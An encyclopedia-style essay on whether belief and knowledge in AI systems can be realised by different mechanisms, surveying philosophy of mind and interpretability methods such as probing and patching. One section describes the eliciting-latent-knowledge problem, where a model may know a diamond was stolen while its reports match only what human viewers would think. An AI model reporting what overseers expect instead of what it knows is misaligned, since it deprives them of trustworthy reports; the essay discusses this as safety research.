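# Multiple realisability of knowledge and belief in AI systems

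## Knowledge, belief and the mechanisms that could realise them

Multiple realisability is the possibility that different mechanisms underlie the same kind of state in different systems. Philosophers of mind first discussed it in connection with animals: a human and an octopus can both be hungry, although their brains differ greatly. The same possibility now arises for artificial intelligence. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, often answer factual questions correctly, and people naturally say that the models know the answers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside these models, would like to check such claims by finding the knowledge or belief itself. What they can find depends on whether believing something involves one characteristic mechanism or any of several.

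### Propositions, beliefs and knowledge

A proposition is what a sentence expresses. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and its French translation are two sentences that express the same proposition. Belief is an attitude towards a proposition, roughly the one people have, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), whenever they take something to be the case. Hope and fear are other attitudes people can have towards the same proposition. Believing in this sense takes no conscious thought (nearly everyone believes that they have a head, though they seldom think about it), and the word does not imply doubt.

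Knowledge requires more than belief. A person can believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia but cannot know it, because it is false. Even a true belief may not be knowledge. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), William flips a coin and confidently believes, for no reason, that it will land tails. It does, but William did not know that it would. Most accounts therefore add a further condition, though philosophers disagree about what it is. Some philosophers also recognise a looser sense of "know" that requires only true belief. For example, a teacher who wonders how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may just want to count correct answers. Much casual talk about what chatbots know seems to use this looser sense.

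According to functionalism, an influential view, a state counts as a belief, a pain or a hope because of what it does in the system, not what it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates this with a deliberately simple account of pain. Bodily injury tends to cause pain, and pain tends to cause anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire for the pain to stop, and wincing or moaning. This pattern of typical causes and effects is the functional role of pain, and whatever fills that role in a particular creature is the realiser. The realiser might be the firing of certain nerve fibres in humans and something made of silicon in a Martian.

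The same analysis can apply to beliefs. Suppose a robot stores, in its machine language, a sentence meaning that the chemical formula for water is H2O. When someone asks which elements make up water, the robot retrieves the sentence and works out a suitable reply. On some theories of belief, the stored sentence and its readiness for use together realise the robot's belief about water.

### Putnam's argument

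Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967 as "Psychological predicates", argued against the identity theory of mind. On that theory, every kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, much as water is H2O. For this to be true of pain, he argued, there would have to be some physical-chemical state that a brain is in when, and only when, its owner is in pain. Mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any extraterrestrials that feel pain would all have to be capable of that state, and no creature incapable of pain could be in it.

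Putnam thought this was possible. Octopus and mammal eyes evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, and ended up with almost the same structure, so perhaps evolution everywhere arrives at one physical correlate of pain. But he called this "certainly an ambitious hypothesis", and the identity theorist needs it to hold for every mental state, so a single exception would refute the theory. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that one exists, and offered hunger in mammals and octopuses as a candidate.

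The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* reduces the argument to two premises and a conclusion, which come to this:

1. Distinct kinds of physical state can realise at least some kinds of mental state.
2. If distinct kinds of physical state can realise a kind of mental state, that mental kind is not identical with any one of them.
3. So at least some kinds of mental state are not identical with any one kind of physical state.

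The conclusion follows if the premises are true. An identity theorist could try to avoid it by counting "the mammal's state or the octopus's state" as a single physical state, but Putnam dismissed this move as ad hoc. Later critics have raised more objections, particularly about whether the first premise is true.

Putnam presented the argument as an empirical hypothesis, and his examples were pain and hunger. It concludes only that some mental states are multiply realisable, so a person could accept every step and still hold that belief, unlike hunger, has just one kind of realiser.

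Putnam proposed functional states in place of brain states and described them with a machine table. For each state of the organism and each set of sensory inputs, the table gives the probabilities of the next state and of each movement. The table defines a state purely by these connections, so someone could have the whole table, know which state the organism is in, and predict much of its behaviour without knowing what the state physically consists of. Putnam also remarked that similar behaviour in two systems is some reason to suspect similar functional organisation, but a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details. This reasoning applies well beyond animals.

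His case against the identity theory needs only the *possibility* of different realisers. Identity theorists held that pain and its brain state go together as a matter of scientific law, so a robot that could feel pain without that brain state would count against them even if nobody ever built it. This possibility is called multiple realisability. Multiple realisation is the stronger claim that different realisers actually exist, and supporting it requires finding them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives memory as a likely case, since humans remember by means of the hippocampus and bees by means of their mushroom bodies, which are very different structures. Researchers who study the internals of today's language models mostly need to know about realisation, because the mere possibility of an exotic mechanism doesn't show how often training produces one.

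When two people share a belief, they have two instances, or tokens, of one type of state, and each token could have a different kind of realiser. The philosopher Terence Horgan went further in 1993, suggesting that multiple realisability "might well begin at home", in a single human brain at a single moment (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The comparable cases in AI are two separately trained models, one model before and after further training, and one model working on two different prompts.

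The same program can run on chips from different manufacturers, so different hardware can realise whatever the program does. This settles very little about the harder question of whether two different computations could both realise, for example, the belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Putnam argued in 1988, against his own earlier theory, that systems in different computational states can share a mental state.

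### What a language model consists of

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To write an answer, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Most of today's language models use a design called the transformer.

The parameters of a network are the numbers that training sets, and a large model has many billions of them. Training, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), runs the network on enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts each parameter to make the actual next token more probable. In ordinary use, the parameters then stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the numbers that the network computes while it processes a particular prompt, so they change with the text. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*,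 Chalmers (2025) connects this difference with an older philosophical distinction between lasting beliefs and judgements that are active at the moment. A person who is asleep, for example, still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network the parameters would encode lasting beliefs and the activations would encode active judgements.

The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then go through a series of layers, dozens in a large model, and each layer adds something to every vector. A layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information from one place in the text to another. At the last word of "The capital of Australia is", an attention head computes a weight for each token so far, then brings over a mixture of information from those tokens, with more coming from those with higher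 weights. One head might bring information from "Australia" and another from "capital".

The second part is the feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately and contains thousands of neurons. In the simplest version a neuron computes one number,

$a = f(w \cdot x + b)$,

where $x$ is the vector that arrives, $w$ and $b$ are parameters, and $f$ is a function that turns negative values into zero. The neuron then contributes $a$ times a second vector of parameters, $v$, to the layer's output. In effect $w$ fixes a pattern to match, and $v$ fixes what to add when the pattern is present. A neuron whose $w$ matched "capital of Australia" and whose $v$ favoured "Canberra" would be about the simplest stored fact imaginable. Real networks need not be anywhere near so tidy. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

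### Probing, ablation and patching

To probe a network, a researcher collects its activations on many inputs, labels each input by whether some property holds, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the activations. The probe is usually linear, meaning that it checks whether a weighted sum of the activations exceeds a threshold. The researcher then measures its accuracy on inputs that were not used in training. Chalmers describes a 2021 study in which Belinda Li and colleagues gave a network sentences about a miniature world, such as "The key is in the chest", and trained probes to determine from the activations whether the chest contained the key. High accuracy shows that the information is present at that place in the network, but does not show whether the network uses it.

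Ablation means removing part of a network to see how its output changes. The researcher sets the output of a neuron or an attention head to zero, or replaces it with its average over many inputs, and runs the network again. Suppose the probability of "Canberra" drops from 0.9 to 0.1, but the model still writes fluent English and gets other capitals right. That is good evidence that the part contributed to this answer. If the model produces gibberish instead, the part may do a general job that isn't specific to Australia. If nothing changes, the part may have played no role, or other parts may have compensated for its loss.

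Patching needs at least two runs of the network. In the best-known example, which Chalmers recounts, Meng and colleagues (2022) gave a model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it continued with "Paris". They ran it again with the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" corrupted, so that it no longer produced "Paris". Then they restored activations from the first run to the corrupted one, a piece at a time, to see which brought the answer back. The last layer at the final token mattered most, as expected, since the output comes directly from it. Certain activations in a middle layer mattered next most. This kind of result identifies activations that are enough to restore an answer, given everything else the network is doing.

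A functional role has both typical causes and typical effects, and probing and patching each give evidence about one of these. Chalmers points out that probing relies on information, the correlation between an activation and what lies upstream of it, whereas patching relies on use, the activation's effect on what comes later. It therefore makes sense to combine the methods, as Kenneth Li and colleagues did in 2023 with a network trained on the board game Othello. Their probe could determine from the activations whether a given square held a black tile. When they altered the activations so that the probe's reading changed from black to white, the network's moves changed to suit a white tile.

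### Four systems that answer "Canberra"

Imagine four systems. Somebody asks each of them for the capital of Australia, and each replies "Canberra".

The storing system has parameters that link "capital" and "Australia" directly to "Canberra". The inferring system lacks that link. When asked, it derives the answer from other facts encoded in its parameters, for instance that Australia's parliament meets in Canberra and that parliaments usually meet in capitals. The copying system has neither the link nor these other facts. Its prompt includes a travel article that mentions the capital by name, and an attention head copies the name from the article to the output, so the system can't answer without the article.

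The table system stores a list with an answer to every possible question, finds the question in the list and prints the answer. It resembles a machine that Block imagined in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which holds a conversation by looking up its replies among all the sensible conversations of a certain length. Nobody could build such a system. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are $10^{80}$ strings of twenty words, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe, and a useful table would have to cover longer strings than that. But the idea is coherent, which is all Block's argument requires. He argued that two systems could be exactly alike in everything they do and would do, yet differ in the processing that produces their behaviour.

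The answer "Canberra" alone does not distinguish the four systems, though further questions would separate some of them. If we replace the travel article with one that names Sydney, the copying system will answer "Sydney". If we give the inferring system convincing evidence that parliament has moved to Melbourne, its answer may change too. But the table can match any of the other three on every input up to a given length, because whoever fills it in can enter the answers that system would give.

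*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, describes a similar case. Bob hears the question "What is the capital of France?" and says "Paris". Normally the explanation is that he learned it at school and remembers. Now suppose that the relevant part of his brain is gone, and a tiny machine in its place computes the answer and makes his neurons produce the word. Christiano and colleagues think it would then be plainly wrong to say that Bob gave that answer because he learned it at school. The correct explanation of his answer therefore depends on the mechanism, even if it is undecided whether he still knows that Paris is the capital.

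### The practical problem

Suppose a researcher finds that a probe on a small group of neurons in the storing system detects the fact, that ablating those neurons removes the answer, and that patching their activations into a corrupted run restores it. This is strong evidence about how the storing system produces "Canberra". If the researcher then searches the corresponding neurons of the inferring system and finds nothing, that does not show that the inferring system lacks the belief.

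That conclusion is reasonable only if belief has a single kind of realiser and the researcher has identified it correctly. If belief has many kinds, the search has ruled out only one mechanism, and the success with the storing system may reveal little about how any other model believes anything. A single model might also use different mechanisms on different occasions. It might draw on a stored association when the question comes alone, but copy the answer from the prompt when the prompt includes a travel article that contains it.

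In AI safety this difficulty is part of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Christiano and colleagues introduced it with an imaginary security system that guards a diamond and includes a model that predicts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond while the cameras still show it in place. The model must somehow take the tampering into account to predict the footage correctly, so in an intuitive sense it knows that the diamond is gone, while the people watching the footage do not. They would like to train the system to tell them, but they can only check its answers in cases they understand themselves. In those cases, a system that reports what the model knows gives the same answers as one that reports what a human viewer would think.

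In the hardest version of the problem, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" seeks a training strategy under which the system will "report what it knows no matter how SGD shapes its mind internally". The strategy has to work for every internal form that training might give to a piece of knowledge. A mechanism that would defeat a proposed method therefore counts against it if training could produce that mechanism, even if no existing model has it. In one of the paper's examples, a human thinks of the diamond as having a location, such as "inside the vault" or "in the robber's bag", but the model might instead have a separate variable for every point in space, recording what is at that point. A search for a variable that represents the diamond's location would then fail, even though the model contains the information.

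Christiano and colleagues listed informal signs of knowledge but did not formally define it. One sign is a feature of the model's computation that correlates robustly with the fact in question, where that correlation is what helps the model do well in training. This describes a role that the single location variable and the thousands of separate ones fit equally well, so a researcher cannot use it to decide which mechanism to look for. Relying on behaviour instead of internals also has limits. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct.

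## Choosing what belief requires of a system's insides

The researcher who located the neurons behind "Canberra" in the storing system has learned something about a mechanism. Getting from there to a conclusion about belief takes another premise, which no experiment on the network can supply. In full, the inference goes like this:

1. The system has an internal state that carries the information that Canberra is the capital of Australia and that drives the system's answers.
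2. Any system with an internal state like that believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia.
3. So the system believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

The second line is part of a theory of belief. Concluding from the failed search that the inferring system lacks the belief would require a different premise, that *only* systems with such a state have it. One can accept either claim and reject the other. For example, a stored sentence might be enough for belief even if many other arrangements would also be enough.

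Philosophers disagree about what a system needs in order to have beliefs. Representationalists require a certain kind of internal state, dispositionalists require a pattern of actual and potential reactions, and interpretationists require behaviour that we can explain well by attributing beliefs and desires to the system. A theory that requires less of a system's insides allows more kinds of system to have beliefs.

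### Beliefs as internal representations

According to representationalism, a system believes a proposition when it has an internal representation that has that proposition as its content and plays the causal role of a belief. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) uses a version from Jerry Fodor, the view's best-known defender. Fodor required that beliefs be true or false, that they have causal powers, and that the generalisations of everyday psychology be mostly true of them. One such generalisation is that people who believe that snow will make the train late, and then learn that it is snowing, usually come to believe that the train will be late.

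Fodor thought that beliefs were sentences in an inner language, which neatly explains the train example. If a system has "if it snows, the train will be late" and "it is snowing" written inside it, a process that responds only to the shapes of the symbols can add "the train will be late", much as a pocket calculator gets sums right without understanding numbers. The beliefs that cause the new belief are then also the reasons for it. This is probably the best argument for representationalism, because a theory that leaves out the internal states can't explain this match between causes and reasons.

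The word "representation" needs some care, since machine learning researchers often use it for any activation between input and output. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers four conditions that are together enough for an internal state $R$ to represent a feature $z$. $R$ must carry information about $z$, the system must be able to exploit that information, exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to $z$, and $R$ must play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman measures information as

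$I(R, z) = H(R) - H(R \mid z)$,

where $H(R)$ is the average surprise at learning the value of $R$, and $H(R \mid z)$ is the average surprise that remains for someone who already knows $z$. If $R$ and $z$ have nothing to do with each other, the result is zero. The other conditions exclude information that a system has but doesn't use. A person who only ever uses a map of Toronto to mop up spilled milk isn't exploiting what it shows about the streets. Yetman takes no position on whether representations of this kind are beliefs.

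None of these conditions requires neurons, so representationalism allows many realisers as long as they have the right organisation. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss an unusually literal example, the "language agents" that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent combines a language model with a planning routine and a memory, which is a text file of observations. The language model uses the relevant entries to plan the agent's day. One agent started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and it invited other residents and asked what they would like to do there. Its candidate beliefs are English sentences stored in the file, so a researcher would not find them by searching only the model's parameters. These sentences are true or false, they affect what the agent does, and everyday psychology predicts the results fairly well. Goldstein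 and Kirk-Giannini therefore find it hard to deny that such agents have beliefs in Fodor's sense.

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum defend a more demanding version in *Against Dispositionalism* (2018). They hold that a belief is a relation to a structured mental representation, and that psychological generalisations about how people acquire, store and change beliefs determine which relation it is. In their view, a scientific theory of belief has to describe the architecture that produces the behaviour. The more human detail the generalisations contain, the fewer realisers they allow. With enough detail, they would exclude a language model simply because it does not revise or forget things as people do, which critics of such theories call chauvinism.

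Dennett raised a different problem in a 1977 review of Fodor's *The Language of Thought*. A programmer might say of a chess program that it thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark could be true and useful for beating the program, although nothing in the code explicitly represents bringing the queen out early. The tendency emerges from everything else the program does. Fodor answered in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that the program only has to represent what it uses as a step in its processing. If "get the queen out early" is never such a step, the program never has that thought and doesn't need to represent it.

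That seems right about the queen, but it implies that people have fewer beliefs than we ordinarily think. Most readers would say they already believed that Canberra has fewer than a billion inhabitants, though hardly any of them had stored a representation of this. A representationalist can say that they were only disposed to form the belief as soon as the question came up. On that account, the system that infers its answer does not believe that Canberra is the capital until somebody asks.

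### Beliefs as dispositions

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel gives the example of someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. This person tends to say so if asked, refuses to wear them, recoils at the sight of them and thinks less of a friend's taste when the friend wears them. On Schwitzgebel's dispositionalist view, having this pattern of dispositions across a wide range of situations is all there is to having the belief. The pattern includes outward behaviour, conscious experiences such as revulsion, and "cognitive" dispositions such as drawing further conclusions, but not brain states or low-level architecture.

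He compares beliefs with personality traits. Extraverts have brains that make them extraverted, but a person with a very different brain and exactly the same tendencies would be just as extraverted.

Schwitzgebel argues partly from what people want to know when they ask about beliefs. Suppose your friend Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, and your friend Jordan has all the same reactions but a radically different internal architecture. We could reserve "believe" for Trina and say that Jordan "schmelieves" it. But anyone buying them birthday presents would want a word for what they have in common, and would want to use it for new acquaintances whose architecture is unknown. He thinks "believe" has had this more useful meaning all along, or should have.

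One complaint about dispositionalism is that it is unscientific. A doctor who says that a pill puts people to sleep because it has a tendency to put people to sleep has not explained much, and "she refused the dungarees because she believes they are hideous" could look similarly empty if the belief partly consists in a tendency to refuse them. Schwitzgebel replies that investigating the architecture is worthwhile but produces a science of humans, or of mammals. A general theory of belief has to cover aliens and AI systems too, and it should not exclude them in advance because they have different insides. He adds that personality psychology is scientific even though it stays at the level of dispositions. This is a good reply about what the word "belief" should cover, but researchers still need to find out what produces the dispositions, particularly when they want to predict what a system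 will do in untested situations.

Schwitzgebel includes conscious experience in the pattern of dispositions that makes up belief, so a system with no conscious experience would be at best an in-between case of a believer. For AI he proposes a substitute, belief\*, which requires only the behavioural dispositions and the cognitive ones that can be defined in terms of them. A language model would have the belief\* that Paris is the capital of France only if, among other things, it consistently said so when asked and frequently relied on it when answering other questions. The model's internal workings matter only because they support these dispositions.

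### Beliefs as the best explanation of behaviour

Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett are its most prominent defenders. The interpreter has to assign beliefs and desires together, because neither predicts anything alone. A man who carries an umbrella may believe that it will rain and want to stay dry, or he may believe that it will stay fine and want something to lean on. The interpreter can tell which interpretation is better only from the rest of his behaviour.

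One of Dennett's reasons comes from a thought experiment in "Brain Writing and Mind Reading" (1975). He imagined that surgeons had cracked the brain's code and could write the sentence "I have an older brother living in Cleveland" into the brain of a man called Tom. When a friend asks Tom whether he has any brothers or sisters, he mentions the brother in Cleveland. When the friend asks for the brother's name, Tom may wonder why he said that and take it back, or he may insist that he is an only child *and* has an older brother living in Cleveland. Dennett argued that in either case the surgeons have failed to give Tom the belief, because believing that you have a brother involves too many other beliefs and expectations for one inserted sentence to be enough.

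Researchers now do something like this to language models by editing their parameters. Chalmers describes edits that make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model will advise someone who wants to see the tower to fly to Rome, but given "Rome has a tower called", it does not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Dennett's argument is a reason to test such edits with many different questions, and it is a strong objection to treating a single stored item as sufficient for belief. It is a weaker objection to representationalism itself, because Fodor also required the stored item to affect reasoning as everyday psychology would predict.

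Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report Dennett's condition that talk of beliefs must explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. This answers the worry that interpretationism attributes beliefs too readily. Someone could predict a thermometer's readings by saying that it believes the room is warm and wants to report the temperature, but this adds nothing to the explanation of the thermometer as an artefact. The Smallville agent's goal of holding a party does add something, because without it there is little to connect the dozens of separate conversations.

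Like dispositionalism, interpretationism allows a very wide range of realisers. An interpretability researcher can still help an interpretationist by discovering that a model will behave strangely in untested circumstances, but the discovery matters because of the behaviour it predicts.

### Block's case against relying on behaviour

The machine that Block described in 1981, which the table system resembles, was meant to refute any view on which good enough behaviour guarantees intelligence. His target was the idea that being intelligent just is having the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever somebody says. His argument was short:

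1. A machine that finds its replies in a table of sensible conversations has that capacity, at least for conversations up to some fixed length.
2. The machine is not intelligent.
3. So the capacity to respond sensibly is not enough for intelligence.

The second premise rests on people having worked out all the sensible replies beforehand. Block said the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster".

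His conclusion was about intelligence, and applying it to belief takes a further step. In the table system, changing the answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" would not affect the answer to "In which city does Australia's parliament meet?" Nothing in the system represents Canberra across different questions, and its answers are consistent only because whoever filled in the table took care to make them so. If belief requires an internal state that contributes to many different answers, the table has no beliefs about Canberra.

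Block's argument rules out some inner structures but gives no reason to prefer any one of the others. Belief could be realised in thousands of ways even if a table of answers is not one of them.

An interpretationist can accept that the table has beliefs. Schwitzgebel acknowledges that on purely behavioural theories, a solid block of balsa wood that always reacted like a person with a certain belief would have that belief. Neither such a block nor a useful table could exist, so it is hard to know how much weight to give intuitions about them. But a theory of what belief *is* should cover imaginary cases too. The fact that the table could not be built supports a more modest claim, that excellent behaviour in a system of realistic size is good evidence that something other than a table produces it.

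Small networks do sometimes memorise answers, though. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a network on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 is 2. Early in training, the network got every training example right but did badly on new ones because it had memorised the answers. Later it learned a general method, which amounts to adding positions on a circle, and then lost the memorised answers. Nobody could have told the early network from the late one by their answers to the training examples alone. Yetman argues that lookup also fails to explain some of what large language models do, which leaves explanations in terms of representations.

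### Networks that store everything in the same weights

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if a certain kind of neural network, which is nothing like a table, is the right model of human memory, then people have no beliefs. They did not claim that it is the right model. "Connectionism" was the usual name for research that modelled the mind with such networks, and "folk psychology" is what philosophers call the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires.

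The first premise of Ramsey and colleagues is that everyday psychology treats beliefs as separate causes, each of which can be active without the others. In one example, Inspector Clouseau hears a butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs, so he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have used either belief or both, and we ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which he used. We also assume that a person can lose one belief and keep the rest, like a man who wakes from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. Ramsey and colleagues use the term "propositional modularity" for the claim that beliefs are separate, have meanings, and cause other beliefs and behaviour in this way.

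Their second premise is that some networks have nothing like this inside. They trained one, Network A, to judge sixteen simple propositions such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It had sixteen input units, which received each proposition as a string of ones and zeros, then four hidden units and one output unit. Training stopped once the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which had appeared in training.

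No single part of Network A stores "Dogs have fur". Many of the weights contribute to every answer, and each weight helps to encode many propositions. They argued that it therefore makes no sense to ask whether the network used its information about dogs' fur when it answered a question about cats. They then trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and none of the differences was identifiable as the new belief.

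They concluded from the two premises that nothing in such a network could be a belief. They added that if networks like this gave the best account of human memory, beliefs would turn out not to exist, just like phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off.

The comparison of Networks A and B is also an argument about multiple realisation. Both networks encode the information that dogs have fur, and so would endlessly many others with slightly different training. Described in terms of weights and units, these networks have nothing in common that would support scientific laws about them. Ramsey and colleagues called them "a chaotically disjunctive set". A functionalist can reply that the networks only need to share a functional role, since the physiology of hunger may look just as varied across octopuses and mammals. But this reply works only if the networks share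 the role of a belief, and according to the first premise they don't, because part of that role is being separately active.

#### Whether beliefs must be separately active

Bogdan (2015) rejects the first premise. He sees everyday psychology as a social practice of collecting and sharing information about other people, not as an early scientific theory, and denies that it commits anyone to a definite architecture. Andy Clark took a position in between, which Stich describes and then criticises in *Do True Believers Exist?* Clark agreed that individual beliefs must be causes, but denied that each needs its own separate state. He also required believers to grasp the concepts involved and to have a conscious mental life. Stich concedes that if Dennett's more instrumentalist remarks are right, no discovery about mechanisms could show that a well-behaved organism lacks beliefs.

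The Clouseau example does have some force against these replies. People, including lawyers, do argue about which reason someone acted on. But they also accept that some cases have no clear answer, and they probably wouldn't stop saying that Clouseau believed the hotel was closed if the question about his inference turned out to have no answer. The premise is more convincing as a description of some beliefs than as a condition that every belief must meet.

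#### Whether the network lacks separately active beliefs

Clark also rejected the second premise. Suppose somebody sees a car crash and phones for an ambulance. They would not have phoned if they hadn't believed there had been a crash, but they would have phoned even if they hadn't believed that cats have fur. So the belief about the crash caused the call and the belief about cats did not, and we can know this without finding either belief in the brain.

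Stich objected that Clark's test fails when another belief could have led to the same conclusion. Suppose that Clouseau relied only on his belief about the train, but that without it he might have remembered the hotel and concluded the same thing. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train played no part.

Ablation experiments have the same weakness, because they remove something and check whether the result changes. One remedy is to keep the belief about the hotel inactive, as it actually was, while removing the belief about the train. The conclusion then disappears, as it should. A researcher can do this in a language model by patching, but only after finding separate states for the two beliefs, and the dispute is about whether such states exist.

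Ramsey and colleagues considered two things in a network that might count as a belief. The first was the pattern of activity in the four hidden units when the network receives "Dogs have fur". They objected that beliefs last for years and people have huge numbers of them at once, while a network shows one pattern at a time. The second was the network's lasting disposition to produce that pattern. They agreed that this would last, but argued that one such disposition could not be active while the others stayed idle. They admitted that a network might store its propositions separately in some hidden code, and that finding such a code would seriously undermine their argument, but they saw no reason to expect one.

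There is now some reason to expect separately active states in large language models. Goldstein and Levinstein cite 2025 work by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, gets from a question to an answer. In some cases the model combined two separately stored facts to answer a question that required both. That looks a lot like one belief being active while others are idle. This may not hold for every fact in every model, and the mixed results of editing what a model stores about the Eiffel Tower suggest that it often holds only partly. Still, we can't infer from a network with four hidden units that language models lack separately active states.

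#### Whether the conclusion would follow

Even if both premises were true, beliefs might still exist, and everyday psychology might just be wrong about what they are like. Astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets, but the planets still existed. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* points out that connectionism would not show everyday psychology to be false merely by failing to support it. Quantum physics does not support our ordinary ideas about middle-sized objects, but it does not follow that there are no tables or chairs.

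Stich himself came to doubt this last step, from "common sense says false things about beliefs" to "there are no beliefs", because it requires a theory of what the word "belief" refers to. If the word refers only to something that fits nearly everything people say about beliefs, then a few errors would mean that there are no beliefs, and the same standard would rule out most other things. If it refers to whatever inner state people have been talking about all along, then almost no error could show that there are no beliefs, and we might have to say that phlogiston exists and is really oxygen. Stich concluded that the claim that there are no beliefs is probably neither true nor false.

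### Propositional interpretability

Chalmers thinks that people can have beliefs even if their brains are not built around them, and that the same goes for AI systems. He calls the project of finding such states propositional interpretability, which means explaining a system in terms of its attitudes to propositions and not just the concepts active in it. The difference matters for safety because a model in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even identifying the complete proposition isn't enough, because a system that believes a war has started is in a very different state from one that wants a war to start.

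The long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning the game, then a judgement, with 80 per cent confidence, that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. No log could be complete, because a system that believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that either Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese, along with endlessly many similar claims. A log would therefore have to be limited to the active or the most important attitudes.

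The project has a precedent in the philosopher David Lewis's 1974 puzzle of how to work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means, given all the physical facts about him. Nobody has all the physical facts about a person, but researchers can in principle inspect every parameter and activation in an AI system, so the hard part is finding rules for getting from these numbers to propositions. Chalmers calls a theory that would supply such rules a psychosemantics, and nobody has a complete one.

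Without such rules, a researcher can describe a mechanism in detail and still not know what it represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the *vehicle* of a representation, something inside the model such as a direction in activation space, from its *content*, what the vehicle stands for. A pattern of activity might stand for cats, cat-shaped things, or the word "cat", and an experiment with ordinary photographs and captions could give the same results in all three cases.

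Theories of content mostly rely on information, use or both. A theory based on information alone attributes too much content, because a clever enough observer can extract almost anything from a system. Goedecke, in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, imagines a mind-reader who knows German looking into the brain of someone who doesn't. The mind-reader could combine the brain's reactions to individual letters into a pattern that appears whenever the person sees a German verb, though the person has no idea what a German verb looks like. Theories based on use avoid this problem, since the person does nothing with the pattern. But Chalmers notes that they often leave several interpretations open, so philosophers increasingly combine information with use.

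What a system believes may also depend on its environment. Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that its lakes and oceans contain a different substance, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. A person on Earth and their double on that planet could be identical inside, yet one would have beliefs about H2O and the other about XYZ. If the contents of beliefs depend on surroundings, one mechanism can realise different beliefs in different places, which is the reverse of multiple realisation. Chalmers suggests that interpreters can often use descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here", which would be true of both people's thoughts.

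To avoid a dispute about whether AI systems have minds, he also allows "generalised" attitudes, which do not require a mind. Even a thermostat has them, since it represents the current temperature and has a target temperature as its goal. This makes the research easier to start, but showing that a model has a generalised attitude towards "Canberra is the capital of Australia" does not show that it believes this in the way a person does.

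### What the evidence on language models shows

Goldstein and Levinstein check whether language models meet each theory's requirements. They find strong evidence for internal representations. Their main example is the Othello network, where probes for the state of the board had an error rate of 1.7 per cent. The network did equally well in the quarter of possible positions that researchers had left out of its training. Other studies found activations in Llama-2 models that encode the locations of cities and the dates of events, arranged to match real geography and chronology. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models meet the main requirements of all the leading theories of representation. They also mention some awkward results. For instance, the Othello network may choose its moves with thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general principles.

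They are much less sure about beliefs. A belief has to combine with desires to guide action, and they find the evidence for stable dispositions to act suggestive but inconclusive. They consider instability the most serious problem. Slightly rewording a question can change a model's answer, which makes it hard to say that the model was pursuing any particular goal. One possible response is that each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Another is that the model has a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it does not believe.

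Agents that write software provide better evidence. They divide a task into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails, and it is natural to explain this behaviour by what they believe about the code. Goldstein and Levinstein object that users set the goals of such agents and that each session starts from a blank slate. Neither point seems decisive, because employees also pursue goals that others set, and agents with a lasting memory file, like those in Smallville, do not start from a blank slate.

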